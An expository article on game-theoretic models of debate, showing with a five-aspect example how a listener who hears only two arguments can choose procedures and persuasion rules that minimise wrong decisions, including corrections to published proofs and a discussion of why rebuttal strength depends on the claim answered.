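# Order of arguments and rebuttals in debates before a listener who can hear only a few

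## How two opposed speakers can inform a listener who hears few arguments

In game theory, a debate is a way for a listener who lacks information to get it from two speakers who have it and want opposite decisions. For example, a judge hears a plaintiff and a defendant, or a minister hears one adviser who wants a bridge built and another who wants the plan dropped. Neither speaker cares whether the listener decides well, but she can set the rules: who speaks first, how much each side may say, whether the other side may reply, and what a side must show to win. Economists have built small mathematical models to find which rules most often lead to the right decision when she has time for only a few arguments.

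*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) distinguishes debate from bargaining and war, where the outcome depends heavily on the rivals' power, and from conversation, where the parties share an interest. A listener can usually assume that the speaker in a conversation means to help, but in a debate she has to consider that the speaker may be trying to manipulate her.

### The participants and the rules

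The *listener* is the uninformed party who makes the decision, like a judge who must rule for one side. The *debaters* are the two informed parties, each of whom wants a particular decision whatever the facts are. A defence lawyer, for example, wants an acquittal whether or not the client is guilty.

A debater may offer hard evidence or cheap talk. *Hard evidence* is a disclosure that he can make only if it is true, such as a bank record showing that a payment arrived. *Cheap talk* is a statement that he can make freely, whether or not it is true, such as an assurance that the client is an honest man. With hard evidence, the listener need only worry about what the debater leaves out, but cheap talk may be entirely false. Glazer and Rubinstein allow only hard evidence, and their later expository chapter, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, offers two readings of that assumption.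 Debaters may hate lying or fear getting caught, or making an argument may require them to produce proof along with the claim.

The rules also have two parts. The *procedure* sets who speaks, when, and what kinds of move they can make. For example, the plaintiff calls one witness and then the defendant calls one. The *persuasion rule* sets which side wins after each possible sequence of arguments. For example, the defendant wins if his witness contradicts the plaintiff's witness about the same evening, and loses otherwise. Two courts with the same procedure could reach different verdicts on the same testimony if their persuasion rules differ.

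### Five aspects, thirty-two states

Glazer and Rubinstein use an example small enough to check by hand, in which the right decision depends on five facts, or *aspects*. For the proposed bridge, these could be five expert reports, each of which supports or opposes building it. An aspect has the value 1 if it supports decision O1 (build), which debater 1 wants, and 2 if it supports O2 (do not build), which debater 2 wants. The *state* is the list of the five values in order. Both debaters know the state, but the listener does not.

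Each of the five aspects is equally likely to favour either side, independently of the others, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely states. All aspects weigh the same, so a listener who knew the state would choose the side favoured by at least three of them. Debater 1 deserves to win in 16 states and debater 2 in the other 16. Most states are close, with a three-to-two split in 20 of the 32.

These assumptions are deliberately artificial. No report is more important than another or hints at another's contents, so any odd feature of the best rules must come from the debaters' incentives and the shortage of time.

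In the state (1,1,2,2,1), aspects 1, 2 and 5 support building and aspects 3 and 4 oppose it, so the right decision is O1. An *argument* discloses one aspect that favours the debater making it, and arg(1) is the argument that discloses aspect 1. Debater 1 can make arg(1), arg(2) or arg(5), and Debater 2 can make arg(3) or arg(4). Debater 1 cannot make arg(3) because the third report opposes building. He also cannot concede that the report goes against him, because the model allows him only to make arguments. If each side makes one argument, the listener will see one of six possible pairs. In another state the possible pairs would be different, but each debater would still want the same decision.

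The problem would be easy if the listener could hear three arguments. She would ask debater 1 to show her three aspects in his favour and decide for him if he did. In (1,1,2,2,1) he shows aspects 1, 2 and 5 and wins. In (1,2,2,2,1) only aspects 1 and 5 favour him, so he loses. He can show three aspects in exactly the 16 states where he deserves to win, so the listener always decides correctly without hearing from debater 2. The example has five aspects because with three, a majority is two, and the listener could always decide correctly by asking one speaker for two arguments.

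### Sceptical listeners and rival speakers

The three-argument request works because the listener holds debater 1's failure against him. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) had already studied this kind of inference in a more general setting, where interested parties supply information that others can verify. They found that a listener who thinks strategically, knows which facts matter and knows what the speaker wants may get all the relevant information from a single interested party. Competition between interested parties, which conventional wisdom credits with bringing out that information, may therefore be unnecessary.

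In *Adversary Inferences* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a judge on a United States federal court of appeals, explains how a listener can learn from what a speaker leaves out. He imagines a car salesman who never lies but chooses what to mention. The salesman says that the car gets at least 35 miles to the gallon. A credulous buyer thinks of 40 and supposes that the car is also safe in a crash. A sceptical buyer reasons that a higher figure would have helped the sale and been easy to state, so the true figure must be exactly 35. She also infers that the bumpers, which the salesman hasn't mentioned, must be the weakest the law permits. By assuming the worst about everything left unsaid, she learns from the salesman's omissions as well as from his statements.

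Easterbrook lists five strong conditions for this inference. Someone must be able to verify the statements, and false ones must carry penalties. The listener must know which way the speaker leans. She must know what information matters (a buyer who has never thought about bumpers will not notice that nobody mentioned them). She must know which subjects the speaker knows about, because she can infer nothing from silence that is due to ignorance. And she must be able to decide well once she has the facts.

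A second speaker can sometimes make up for some of what the listener lacks. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between speakers is not generally sufficient when the listener is unsophisticated or ill informed, but that if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove her need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking. Gentzkow and Kamenica later stated the underlying condition, that full revelation follows if, in every state, some speaker wants that state known. A debate over a yes-or-no decision fits this condition well, because whichever side the facts favour, one debater gains when the listener learns them. In (1,1,2,2,1), with no time limit, debater 1 shows aspects 1, 2 and 5, debater 2 shows aspects 3 and 4, and even a listener who does not think strategically can count three against two.

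The evidence also doesn't have to be as complete as in that example. Lipman and Seppi (1992), in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, showed that interested parties may still reveal everything when they can prove very little.

In Easterbrook's account, an adversary trial uses a second sophisticated speaker as a substitute for a sophisticated listener. The defence lawyer can point out what the prosecutor left out. Easterbrook thinks this works poorly. Courts seldom punish lies. Neither side knows everything the other knows, so neither can be sure which omissions to attack. The law also forbids some sound inferences from silence. An American prosecutor, for example, may not ask the jury to draw conclusions from a defendant's decision not to testify. Easterbrook acknowledges that Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi gave a qualified yes when they asked whether juries can interpret selectively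 produced evidence. He identifies the assumptions most likely to fail in court, but his short essay has no data on how often they fail or how many verdicts go wrong as a result.

### Time for two arguments

A listener's scepticism and the rivalry between speakers can each lead the listener to the truth, but only if the speakers can say everything that helps their case. Both fail when the listener can hear only a few arguments, even if every debater is truthful and fully informed.

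When a speaker can make only a few arguments, a sceptical listener can no longer assume the worst about whatever he leaves out. Suppose debater 1 may make only one argument, and in (1,1,2,2,1) he shows aspect 1. He has said nothing about aspects 3 and 4, which go against him, but also nothing about aspects 2 and 5, which are in his favour. The listener cannot tell whether he ran out of time or ran out of evidence. Much the same problem arises with Easterbrook's salesman who does not know about the bumpers.

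Competition is no better if the listener only counts arguments. Each debater has at least one aspect in his favour in every state except the two unanimous ones, so if each side makes one argument, the count is tied in 30 of the 32 states.

A listener may hear only a few arguments because arguments take up time and attention, and evidence costs money to produce. Glazer and Rubinstein give the examples of court cases, where the parties have to bring actual witnesses, and scientific disputes, where a debater may have to explain why his findings support a particular hypothesis. They assume the limit and do not derive it from the time, attention or money involved. In their main model, the listener hears at most two arguments in all. The analysis therefore covers how she can best use two arguments, but not whether a third would be worth hearing.

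Given this limit, the aim is to find the procedure and persuasion rule with the fewest mistakes over the 32 states. A *mistake* is a state in which the debate ends in the decision that a fully informed listener would reject. When the debaters speak at the same time, the debate can end in a lottery between the two decisions, and a lottery with even odds counts as half a mistake. Every mistake counts the same, so rejecting the bridge when all five reports favour it is no worse than rejecting it on a three-to-two split. Glazer and Rubinstein admit that this is often counterintuitive.

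In one example, debater 1 speaks first and debater 2 replies, with one argument each. Debater 2 wins if debater 1 has nothing to say, if debater 1 opens with arg(5), or if debater 2 can answer an argument about any other aspect with an argument about the next one: arg(1) with arg(2), arg(2) with arg(3), and so on. Otherwise, debater 1 wins.

In (1,1,2,2,1), debater 1 loses if he opens with arg(5). He also loses with arg(2), because debater 2 can answer with arg(3). But if he opens with arg(1), debater 2 would need to answer with arg(2), which he can't do because aspect 2 favors debater 1. Debater 1 looks ahead, opens with arg(1) and wins, which is the right result. Game theorists call this outcome an *equilibrium* because neither debater could do better by changing his plan while the other kept to his. To find the mistakes under a persuasion rule, one works out the equilibrium in each of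 the 32 states and checks whether the winner is the debater favored by most aspects.

Under this rule debater 1 wins whenever two neighbouring aspects favour him. He wrongly wins in the four states where the only aspects in his favour are a single neighbouring pair (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5). He wrongly loses in one state, (1,2,1,2,1), where he has a majority but no two neighbours. The listener therefore makes five mistakes, a chance of error of 5/32 or about 16 per cent. That is far better than she could do by counting arguments, though she hears no more evidence than before. She does better because debater 2 must reply with one particular aspect, so his silence on that aspect is informative again.

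All this assumes that the listener announces the rule beforehand and sticks to it, an ability called *commitment*. Commitment could matter because, once the debaters have spoken, she may work out which states would have led them to say what they said, and conclude that the rule now requires the decision less likely to be right. Under the best rule in the five-aspect example, that conflict never arises.

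If the debaters can only make arguments and the listener hears two in all, the fewest mistakes possible is three when one debater speaks and the other replies, four when one debater makes both arguments, and five when the two speak at once.

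## One speaker, two at once, or one after the other

The three procedures differ in who makes the two arguments and in whether the second speaker knows what the first one said. Glazer and Rubinstein give these minima in their published article:

| Procedure | Fewest mistakes | Share of the 32 states |
|---|---|---|
| One debater argues, the other replies | 3 | 9.4% |
| One debater makes both arguments | 4 | 12.5% |
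| Both debaters argue at the same time | 5 | 15.6% |

The figure of five is slightly too high because of an error in the proof, but the ranking is right. For comparison, a listener who heard nothing and tossed a coin would make 16 mistakes on average.

### One debater makes both arguments

Suppose only debater 1 speaks and he has to show two aspects. A persuasion rule is a list of acceptable pairs, and he wins if he *holds* both aspects of any pair on the list, meaning that both favour him. Each pair on the list adds one mistake for the listener, because he wins in the one state where he holds only those two aspects, which are a minority. But if she leaves too many pairs off the list, he will sometimes hold three aspects and have no acceptable pair to show.

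The most obvious rule lets debater 1 win if he can show that any two aspects favor him. He then never loses when he should win, but he wins by mistake in the ten cases where exactly two aspects favor him. The listener would make just as many mistakes if she asked only about aspect 1 and let him win whenever he could show that it favored him, so hearing a second argument doesn't help her under the obvious rule.

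The listener can halve the mistakes by accepting only neighbouring aspects. In the published article, this rule makes the same five mistakes as the earlier rule that required debater 2 to reply with the next aspect, and one of them goes against debater 1. Glazer and Rubinstein's May 2000 draft arranges the aspects in a circle, so 5 and 1 are also neighbours, and all five mistakes favour debater 1.

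The best rule divides the aspects into two groups, {1,2,3} and {4,5}, and requires debater 1 to show two aspects from the same group to win. If he holds three or more aspects, at least two must be in the same group, so he always wins when he deserves to. If he holds one or none, he has no pair to show and rightly loses. Of the ten states in which he holds exactly two, he rightly loses in the six where they come from different groups. He wrongly wins in the other four, where he holds 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

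To see why no list does better, suppose that some list makes four mistakes or fewer.

1. It contains at most four pairs, since each pair costs a mistake.
2. Every aspect appears on it somewhere. If aspect 5 did not, each of the six pairs among the other four aspects would cost a mistake. A pair on the list costs one as usual, and a pair off the list costs one because debater 1 loses when he holds that pair together with aspect 5.
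3. Four pairs have eight places for five aspects, so some aspect appears only once. Call it aspect 1 and its partner aspect 2. That pair costs one mistake.
4. Now take the three pairs among aspects 3, 4 and 5. Any of them that is on the list costs a mistake. Any of them that is off the list also costs one, because debater 1 loses when he holds that pair together with aspect 1. This adds three mistakes, for a total of at least four.

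The same reasoning shows that the rule with two groups is the only one with just four mistakes, apart from versions that renumber the aspects or choose the other debater as the speaker. Listing a pair that joins aspect 2 to aspect 3, 4 or 5 would add a fifth mistake. If no such pair is listed, leaving out a pair from among 3, 4 and 5 would cause two mistakes, since debater 1 would also lose when he held that pair together with aspect 2. So all three pairs from among 3, 4 and 5 have to be on the list.

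All four mistakes favour the side that speaks. If the listener questioned the bridge's opponent instead of its supporter, she would make just as many mistakes, but in each she would wrongly reject a bridge.

### Both debaters argue at the same time

When the debaters argue simultaneously, the persuasion rule has to specify a winner for every pair of arguments, one from each debater. Glazer and Rubinstein again put the five aspects on a circle. Debater 2 wins if the aspect he shows is next to the one debater 1 shows, and debater 1 wins otherwise.

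In 22 states, the debater who deserves to win has an argument that wins whatever the other does. If debater 1 holds three aspects in a row, such as 1, 2 and 3, he shows the middle one. Debater 2 holds neither of its neighbours, so he can't win. The same works when debater 1 holds four or five aspects, because at least three of them must be in a row. If debater 1 holds only aspects 1 and 3, debater 2 shows aspect 2, which is next to both. If debater 1 holds only one aspect, debater 2 holds both its neighbours and shows either.

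Mistakes arise in the other ten states. In (1,1,2,2,2), for example, debater 1 holds the neighbours 1 and 2 and should lose. Debater 2 can defeat aspect 1 by showing aspect 5, and aspect 2 by showing aspect 3. Neither reply defeats both, and he must choose without knowing which aspect debater 1 will show. Each debater can hold the other to a one-half chance of winning by tossing a coin, debater 1 between aspects 1 and 2 and debater 2 between aspects 3 and 5. The state therefore counts as half a mistake. There are five states like this, one for each pair of neighbours on the circle.

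In the remaining five states, debater 1 holds three aspects that are not all in a row, and deserves to win. In (1,1,2,1,2), he holds 1, 2 and 4, and debater 2 holds 3 and 5. Aspect 4 is useless to debater 1 because both 3 and 5 defeat it. Aspect 1 loses only to 5, and aspect 2 loses only to 3, so each debater again has to guess. Each of the ten states adds half a mistake, for a total of five.

Glazer and Rubinstein argue that no simultaneous rule can do better. Their proof starts with the 20 states that split three to two. Each of these counts as half a mistake unless one debater has an argument that is certain to win. The total therefore starts at ten mistakes, and to lower it the listener needs a rule that gives the right side certain wins.

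An argument that defeats two of the opponent's four possible arguments creates one deserved win, in the state where the opponent holds exactly those two aspects. An argument that defeats three creates three deserved wins but also an undeserved one, in the state where the opponent holds all three and so has the majority. An argument that defeats all four causes five mistakes by itself. The two debaters have ten possible arguments and 20 pairings between them, so an argument defeats two others on average. If every argument defeats exactly two, ten states go from half a mistake to none, and five mistakes remain.

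The error in the proof concerns uneven rules, in which some arguments defeat three others. The proof adds a full mistake for each undeserved win, but it had already counted that state as half a mistake, so it should add only another half. With the count corrected, uneven rules become worth considering, and at least one of them makes only 4.5 mistakes. Under that rule, debater 1's aspect 1 loses to 2, his aspect 2 loses to 3 or 5, his 3 loses to 4, his 4 loses to 1 or 5, and his 5 loses to anything. He is certain to win when he should lose in (1,1,2,2,2) and (2,2,1,1,2). The debaters have to guess in (1,2,1,2,2), (1,2,2,1,2), (2,1,1,2,2), (1,2,1,2,1) and (2,1,2,1,1). The rule gives the right result in every other state.

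### One debater argues and the other replies

When debater 2 hears debater 1's argument before answering, he no longer has to guess. The best rule in the published article is the following:

| Debater 1 opens with | Debater 2 wins if he replies with | Debater 1 wins with this opening if he holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
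| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

All three versions, including the May 2000 draft and the later expository chapter by Glazer and Rubinstein, contain the same rule.

The mistakes are easiest to find using the right-hand column. Debater 1 wins a state if he holds all the aspects in at least one row of that column. With one aspect or none, he can't complete any row, so he rightly loses. With four or five, he is missing at most one, so he holds both 1 and 2 or both 3 and 4, and he rightly wins.

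When debater 1 holds exactly two of the five aspects, he should lose, and he does in eight of those ten states. He wins in the other two, (1,1,2,2,2) and (2,2,1,1,2), because debater 2 doesn't hold the aspect he needs to answer. In (1,1,2,2,2), debater 1 opens with aspect 1, and debater 2 needs aspect 2. In (2,2,1,1,2), debater 1 opens with aspect 3, and debater 2 needs aspect 4.

That leaves the ten states in which debater 1 holds exactly three aspects, a bare majority. In three of them he holds both 1 and 2, and in another three he holds both 3 and 4, so he wins those six. He also wins with 2, 3 and 5, with 2, 4 and 5, and with 1, 4 and 5. He loses only in (1,2,1,2,1), where he holds 1, 3 and 5 and debater 2 holds 2 and 4. If he opens with 1, debater 2 replies with 2, and if he opens with 3 or 5, debater 2 replies with 4. He therefore loses despite holding the majority, which brings the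 total to three mistakes.

According to the expository chapter, other rules do equally well. One of them changes a single row, so that aspect 5 loses only to aspect 1. Debater 1 can then win (1,2,1,2,1) by opening with 5, but he also wins (1,2,2,2,1), where he holds only 1 and 5 and should lose. There are still three mistakes, but they now all favour debater 1. A listener who would rather build a bad bridge than reject a good one could therefore choose this version without making more mistakes.

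### How a reply tests more facts

A single speaker who makes two arguments shows the listener two of the five aspects, and she learns nothing directly about the other three. If a second debater replies, she also learns from what he leaves out. Suppose debater 1 opens with aspect 2 and debater 2 answers with aspect 4. Debater 2 would have won by answering with aspect 3 or 5, so the listener can infer that neither favours him. She has heard only about aspects 2 and 4, but she now knows that 2, 3 and 5, a majority, favour debater 1.

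The best rule uses some openings that test two aspects and some that test three. If every opening tested three, debater 1 could never win with a minority, but he has only five openings and there are ten bare majorities. He could defend at most five of them and would wrongly lose with the rest. An opening that tests only two aspects is less exact but covers more bare majorities. For example, the opening with aspect 1 in the table lets him win with all three bare majorities that contain 1 and 2, but it also lets him win wrongly when he holds only those two.

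The proof that three is the minimum follows from this count. An opening that no reply could defeat would cause five mistakes, because debater 1 would win even when the aspect he raised was the only one in his favor, or one of only two. Every useful opening must therefore test at least two aspects, and each pair of aspects that is enough to win causes one mistake.

- With no such pair, debater 1 can defend at most five of the ten bare majorities, which leaves five mistakes.
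- With one pair, he can defend three bare majorities through the pair and at most four through his other openings. The three he can't defend and the mistake for the pair make four.
- With two pairs, he can defend at most six through the pairs and three through his other openings. One bare majority is left over, and with two mistakes for the pairs the total is three.
- With three pairs or more, the pairs alone cost at least three.

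In *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, a set of slides for a reading group, Blanchenay (2010) says that speaking in turn makes it easier for the debater who is right to "corner" his opponent, whether he speaks first or second. If debater 1 is right, he can usually find an opening to which every winning reply is an aspect he holds himself. If debater 2 is right, he sees the opening and can choose the one aspect that answers it.

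Taking turns reduces the number of mistakes to three only when the listener also uses a rule designed for replies. If the listener keeps the circle rule from the simultaneous debate and lets debater 2 speak second, debater 2 wins all ten states in which the debaters previously had to guess. He should win only five of them, so the listener still makes five mistakes. If debater 1 speaks second instead, he wins those ten states, again with five mistakes.

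The circle example also shows why no simultaneous rule can do as well as the best sequential one. Debaters can use any table that names a winner for each pair of arguments while speaking in turn. A debater who was certain to win still wins, and in a state where the two had to guess, whoever speaks second wins. The number of mistakes with simultaneous arguments is therefore the average of the numbers for the two speaking orders, and neither of those can be below three. They can't both equal three, because a three-mistake rule allows at most eight winning replies (the rule in the table has exactly eight), while the two orders divide 20 pairings between them, so at least one has ten or more. A longer count of the same kind shows that simultaneous arguments lead to at least 4.5 mistakes, which is also more than with a single speaker.

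### Letting the first argument decide who speaks next

Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a mixed procedure. Debater 1 opens, and his choice of argument determines whether he must also make the second one or debater 2 replies. The minimum number of mistakes is again three.

They leave the proof to the reader, and it needs only a small change to the count above. When debater 1 has to continue, each continuation that the listener accepts gives him another pair of aspects that is enough to win, but adds one mistake. A rule with fewer than three mistakes could therefore have at most two such pairs. If both start from the same opening, debater 1 has four other openings left for testing three aspects each, instead of three. But the two pairs now share an aspect, so together they cover only five bare majorities instead of six. With the four from the other openings, that makes nine, so he still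 loses one bare majority that he should win.

These minima hold only if the debaters are limited to arguments in their own favour, since other kinds of move let the listener avoid mistakes altogether. She must also be free to choose any rule, however strange. The table for argument and reply follows no pattern that a judge or chairman could easily explain, and every optimal rule of this type violates the Debate Consistency principle, which says that one of any two arguments must defeat the other regardless of which came first.

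If the rule has to be simple, a single speaker can leave the listener with fewer mistakes than two debaters speaking in turn. Suppose that three of the reports on the bridge are by engineers and two by economists, and that the rule can describe reports only as engineering or economic. The best argument-and-reply rule then requires debater 2 to answer an engineering report with another engineering report, and an economic report with the other economic one. This rule makes seven mistakes. The best one-speaker rule, which requires the speaker to show two reports from the same profession, makes only four. Glazer and Rubinstein make this comparison with a group of cities, and Blanchenay also observes that the limits of natural language may remove the advantage of speaking in turn. The result in favour of replies therefore concerns what a listener could achieve with a carefully designed rule, and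 is weaker evidence about debates whose rules people can state in a sentence.

### More aspects and unequal weights

The proofs above rely on counting the states of one small example, so they don't automatically apply to larger ones. In *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates* (2006), Chevaleyre and Maudet began to extend the analysis to any number of aspects and arguments, but only for a single speaker.

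They found that the obvious rule, which accepts any set of arguments of the permitted size, works poorly unless the speaker can show almost a majority of the aspects. With 21 aspects, a majority is eleven. By their formula, a listener who accepts any nine aspects errs in about 31 per cent of states, and one who accepts any ten errs in about 17 per cent. Requiring one particular set of aspects also works poorly, and larger sets are worse. With about 20 aspects, the chance of error is around 40 per cent if the listener names one aspect and rises towards 50 per cent as she names more. With a larger set, the speaker fails so often in states where he deserves to win that hearing more arguments makes her decisions less accurate.

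Rules between these extremes can do much better. Chevaleyre and Maudet generated lists of acceptable sets at random for 21 aspects, and the error fell to 8 per cent with about 100,000 different sets of nine aspects, though such a list is too long to state in a sentence. They also tried the rule that is best for five aspects, which divides the aspects into groups and requires several from the same group. With three arguments and 21 aspects, the lowest error they found was 21 per cent, using seven groups of three and requiring the speaker to show a complete group. With only three groups, the error was 47 per cent. These figures come from limited experiments, not proofs of optimality, so better rules may exist.

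They left argument and reply for future work. The mechanism should still work with more aspects, and a single opening could test more than three of them, since the listener can name as many winning replies as she likes. But the shortage of openings gets worse as aspects are added. Five aspects give five openings for ten bare majorities, seven give seven for 35, and 21 give 21 for 352,716. One argument and one reply are therefore unlikely to keep the error near 9 per cent, though they might still be better than two arguments from one speaker.

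Some models drop the assumption that each piece of evidence settles one equal part of the question. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty in which one speaker sees several equally reliable but imperfect signals about a single fact and can show only one. Under the best rule, the listener puts the signals in order and, if the speaker shows a later one, takes this to mean that all the earlier ones were unfavourable. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) studies debates with evidence of unequal strength and a set number of rounds. If both sides disclose their strongest evidence first, the listener can stop as soon as the side that is behind can no longer catch up.

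The most general results concern simultaneous arguments. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) allows any finite list of states with any probabilities, and some mistakes may be worse for the listener than others. Aspects can therefore have different weights, and one can be evidence about another. A computer can quickly work out how often a given rule goes wrong, but Heckett and Conitzer prove that finding out whether any rule avoids mistakes completely is NP-complete. This means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

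Error can still be low when the evidence is lopsided. In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists on opposite sides know of 40 cases, 32 supporting one side and eight the other, and each may submit four. Both can submit four cases that support their side, so a simple count is tied. But the economist with 32 supporting cases can choose from 35,960 different sets of four, while the other can choose from only 70.

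The politician can exploit this difference by announcing a random list of favoured submissions for each economist beforehand. She includes each possible submission with a probability of about 0.45 per cent, so the economist with eight cases will probably have no favoured submission available, while his opponent will have about 160. A favoured submission beats an ordinary one. If both economists make favoured submissions, she picks the winner from a random table that she also announced beforehand. The economist with more cases has so many options that he can almost always find one that beats everything his opponent might submit. Heckett and Conitzer show that this method lets the politician pick the right side at least 99.99 per cent of the time.

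This is far better than any result in the example with five aspects, but the situations are very different. In that example, most states are close, so the side that deserves to win has only slightly more to choose from than the other side. The politician's rule also involves a table of about 65 million rows and 65 million columns, and it works only if each economist knows which cases the other has. If they don't know this, the politician can rank all the submissions at random and let the higher-ranked one win. The chance of error then falls only in proportion to the advantage in the number of available submissions, and Heckett and Conitzer give an example where no rule does substantially better.

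They also prove that a listener can sometimes make fewer mistakes by choosing the winner at random after certain pairs of arguments. Glazer and Rubinstein consider only rules that don't use chance, so the minima for five aspects hold for those rules. The same framework can represent a debate in turns if one treats each debater's complete plan, including his reply to every possible opening, as a single move. This is manageable for five aspects, but the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of aspects.

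## Why a rebuttal's strength depends on the claim it answers

Under the best argument-and-reply rule for five aspects, a reply's strength depends on the argument it answers. Debater 2 wins by answering the third or fifth report on the bridge with the fourth, but loses by answering the first or second with it. Yet all five reports carry the same weight, and none is evidence about another. Glazer and Rubinstein found that people also judge a reply partly by the argument it answers, and they asked whether this is a fallacy or a sensible way to use limited time.

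### The Debate Consistency principle

Under the *Debate Consistency principle*, exactly one of any two arguments defeats the other, and it is the same one regardless of which is made first. The arguments don't have to form a ranking from best to worst, because x could defeat y, y defeat z and z defeat x, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The best rule breaks the principle in two ways. Suppose one debater raises report 1 and the other raises report 3. Whoever speaks first wins, because only report 2 defeats report 1 and only report 4 defeats report 3. The same is true of reports 1 and 4, and of reports 3 and 5.

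Reports 4 and 5 are each a winning answer to the other, so whoever speaks second wins. The other six pairs obey the principle. Glazer and Rubinstein's 2001 article rules out only the case where the first speaker wins in both orders, while their expository chapter also rules out the case where the second speaker does.

Every optimal rule violates both versions. Five aspects form ten pairs, so a consistent rule has exactly ten winning replies, one for each pair. A rule that makes only three mistakes has at most eight. An opening that tests two aspects has one winning reply, and an opening that tests three has two. The earlier count of bare majorities leaves only two ways to make just three mistakes:

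- Two openings test two aspects each. The other three must then defend one more bare majority each, so they test exactly three aspects, which makes 2 + 6 = 8 winning replies.
- Three openings test two aspects each. They already cost three mistakes, so debater 1 must win with every bare majority. Three pairs drawn from five aspects have to overlap, so they defend at most eight. The other two openings must defend the last two and so test exactly three aspects each, which makes 3 + 4 = 7 winning replies.

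With at most eight winning replies for ten pairs, at least two pairs have none, and in those pairs neither argument defeats the other.

The published proof reaches the same conclusion but contains a small counting error. It assumes that, across all openings, at most eight pairs of aspects can be tested together. The paper's own rule tests nine, because the opening with aspect 2 tests aspects 3 and 5 together although neither defeats the other. Counting winning replies instead repairs the proof.

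The second kind of violation is avoidable. Rubinstein's book *Economics and Language* (2000) claims that every optimal rule contains two arguments that defeat each other, but here is one that doesn't:

| Debater 1 opens with | Debater 2 wins if he replies with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 or 5 |
| 3 | 2 or 5 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Debater 1 wins with the same combinations as under the original rule (1 and 2; 3 and 4; 2, 3 and 5; 2, 4 and 5; 1, 4 and 5). The two rules therefore give the same result in all 32 states, although they differ in which arguments defeat which. Whether one argument "beats" another depends partly on how the listener assigns tests to openings.

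A listener who insisted on consistency would make at least five mistakes instead of three. She can keep to five by arranging the aspects in a circle and letting each argument lose to either of the next two. Debater 1 then wins only if he holds three aspects in a row, so he wrongly loses with the five bare majorities that are not in a row. To see that no consistent rule does better, note first that an opening with no winning reply costs five mistakes by itself. Otherwise, count the openings that test only two aspects:

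- If there are none, the ten winning replies must be spread evenly, two to an opening. The five openings defend five bare majorities and leave five mistakes.
- If there is one, the other four openings share nine replies, so only three of them test exactly three aspects. Together with the pair they defend six bare majorities. The four losses and the mistake for the pair make five.
- If there are two, the other three openings share eight replies. When only one of them tests three aspects, debater 1 can defend seven bare majorities, and the total is again five. When two of them do, the last opening loses to every reply, so by the principle its aspect never defeats anything. Six bare majorities contain that aspect and the two pairs defend only one each, for a total of at least six.
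- If there are three, the other two openings share seven replies and test too many aspects to defend any bare majority. The pairs defend at most eight, so the total is at least five.

Four such openings would leave six replies for the fifth, which can have only four.

### What a skipped argument gives away

The violations make sense because the listener also learns from the winning replies that debater 2 doesn't make. If he answers report 1 with report 3, she can infer that report 2 favours debater 1, who is then ahead by two reports to one. If he answers report 3 with report 1, she can infer that report 4 favours debater 1, who is again ahead by two to one. She hears about reports 1 and 3 in both debates, but the third report she learns about is different in each.

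Reports 4 and 5 defeat each other because debater 1 can win with either one only if he also holds the other. To win with report 4, he must also hold 2 and 5, and to win with report 5, he must also hold 1 and 4. Debater 2 can therefore defeat either opening by producing the other report of the pair, which shows that debater 1 does not hold it.

Glazer and Rubinstein think something similar happens in ordinary arguments. In their example, a debater claims that the level of education has risen in most of the world's capitals, and his opponent proves that it has fallen in Bangkok. The debater has equally good proof of a rise in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, but time to present only one. If he presents Manila, the score is one city each. If he presents Mexico City, the audience may wonder why he chose a city so far from Bangkok and conclude that education has fallen in Manila too, which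 would put him behind by two cities to one.

This way of listening can sustain itself. If debaters know that the audience will count skipping a nearer city against them, they will offer the nearest city that supports them. A distant reply then does mean that the nearer cities were unfavourable, so the audience is right to infer this. The inference works only if both sides know which reply is expected first, but it doesn't require Manila to be better evidence than Mexico City.

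A single speaker can give information away in the same way. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, showed that rules limiting a speaker's choice of what to disclose can make his disclosures more informative. Under their model's ordering rule, a speaker who shows signal k concedes signals 1 to k − 1.

For example, suppose that a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the seller has three test results, each of which is right 70 per cent of the time. If he shows a favourable first result, the buyer estimates a 70 per cent chance that the product is good. If he shows the second instead, she infers that the first was unfavourable, and her estimate is 50 per cent because the two results cancel out. If he shows the third, she infers that the first two were unfavourable, and her estimate is 30 per cent. If he shows nothing, she infers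 that all three were unfavourable, and her estimate is about 7 per cent. The seller therefore shows his earliest favourable result, which makes her inferences correct.

If she drew no conclusion from which result the seller chose to show, she would learn from any favourable result only that at least one of the three was favourable. She would put the chance at about 60 per cent whichever he showed. Averaged over all possible results, she would give the false possibility a probability of 42 per cent, compared with 38 per cent when she uses the order. The order is arbitrary, and it helps her only because the seller knows it.

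The philosopher Paul Grice studied similar inferences in conversation. Suppose someone about to go for a walk phones a friend to ask about the weather, and the friend replies, "It is not raining heavily now." The reply would be literally true on a dry day, but most people would conclude that it is raining lightly. Grice explained such inferences by proposing that speakers follow a *cooperative principle*. Listeners expect speakers to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the conversation requires, so they assume the friend would have mentioned a dry day.

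Grice's principle can't explain debates, because a debater isn't trying to help. In Rubinstein's example, a player who has hidden a coin in one hand says, "The coin is in my right hand," and his opponent should learn nothing from it. But where a debater has to prove what he says, the listener can infer from his self-interest what she would infer from a speaker's helpfulness in conversation. He would have used the nearer argument if he could, because it would have helped him to win.

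The inference may even be firmer in a debate than in the weather example, because a debater has a plain motive to use his strongest reply. Rubinstein thinks the weak step there is the assumption that the friend would have mentioned a dry day, since "not raining heavily" already answers the question that matters to someone going for a walk.

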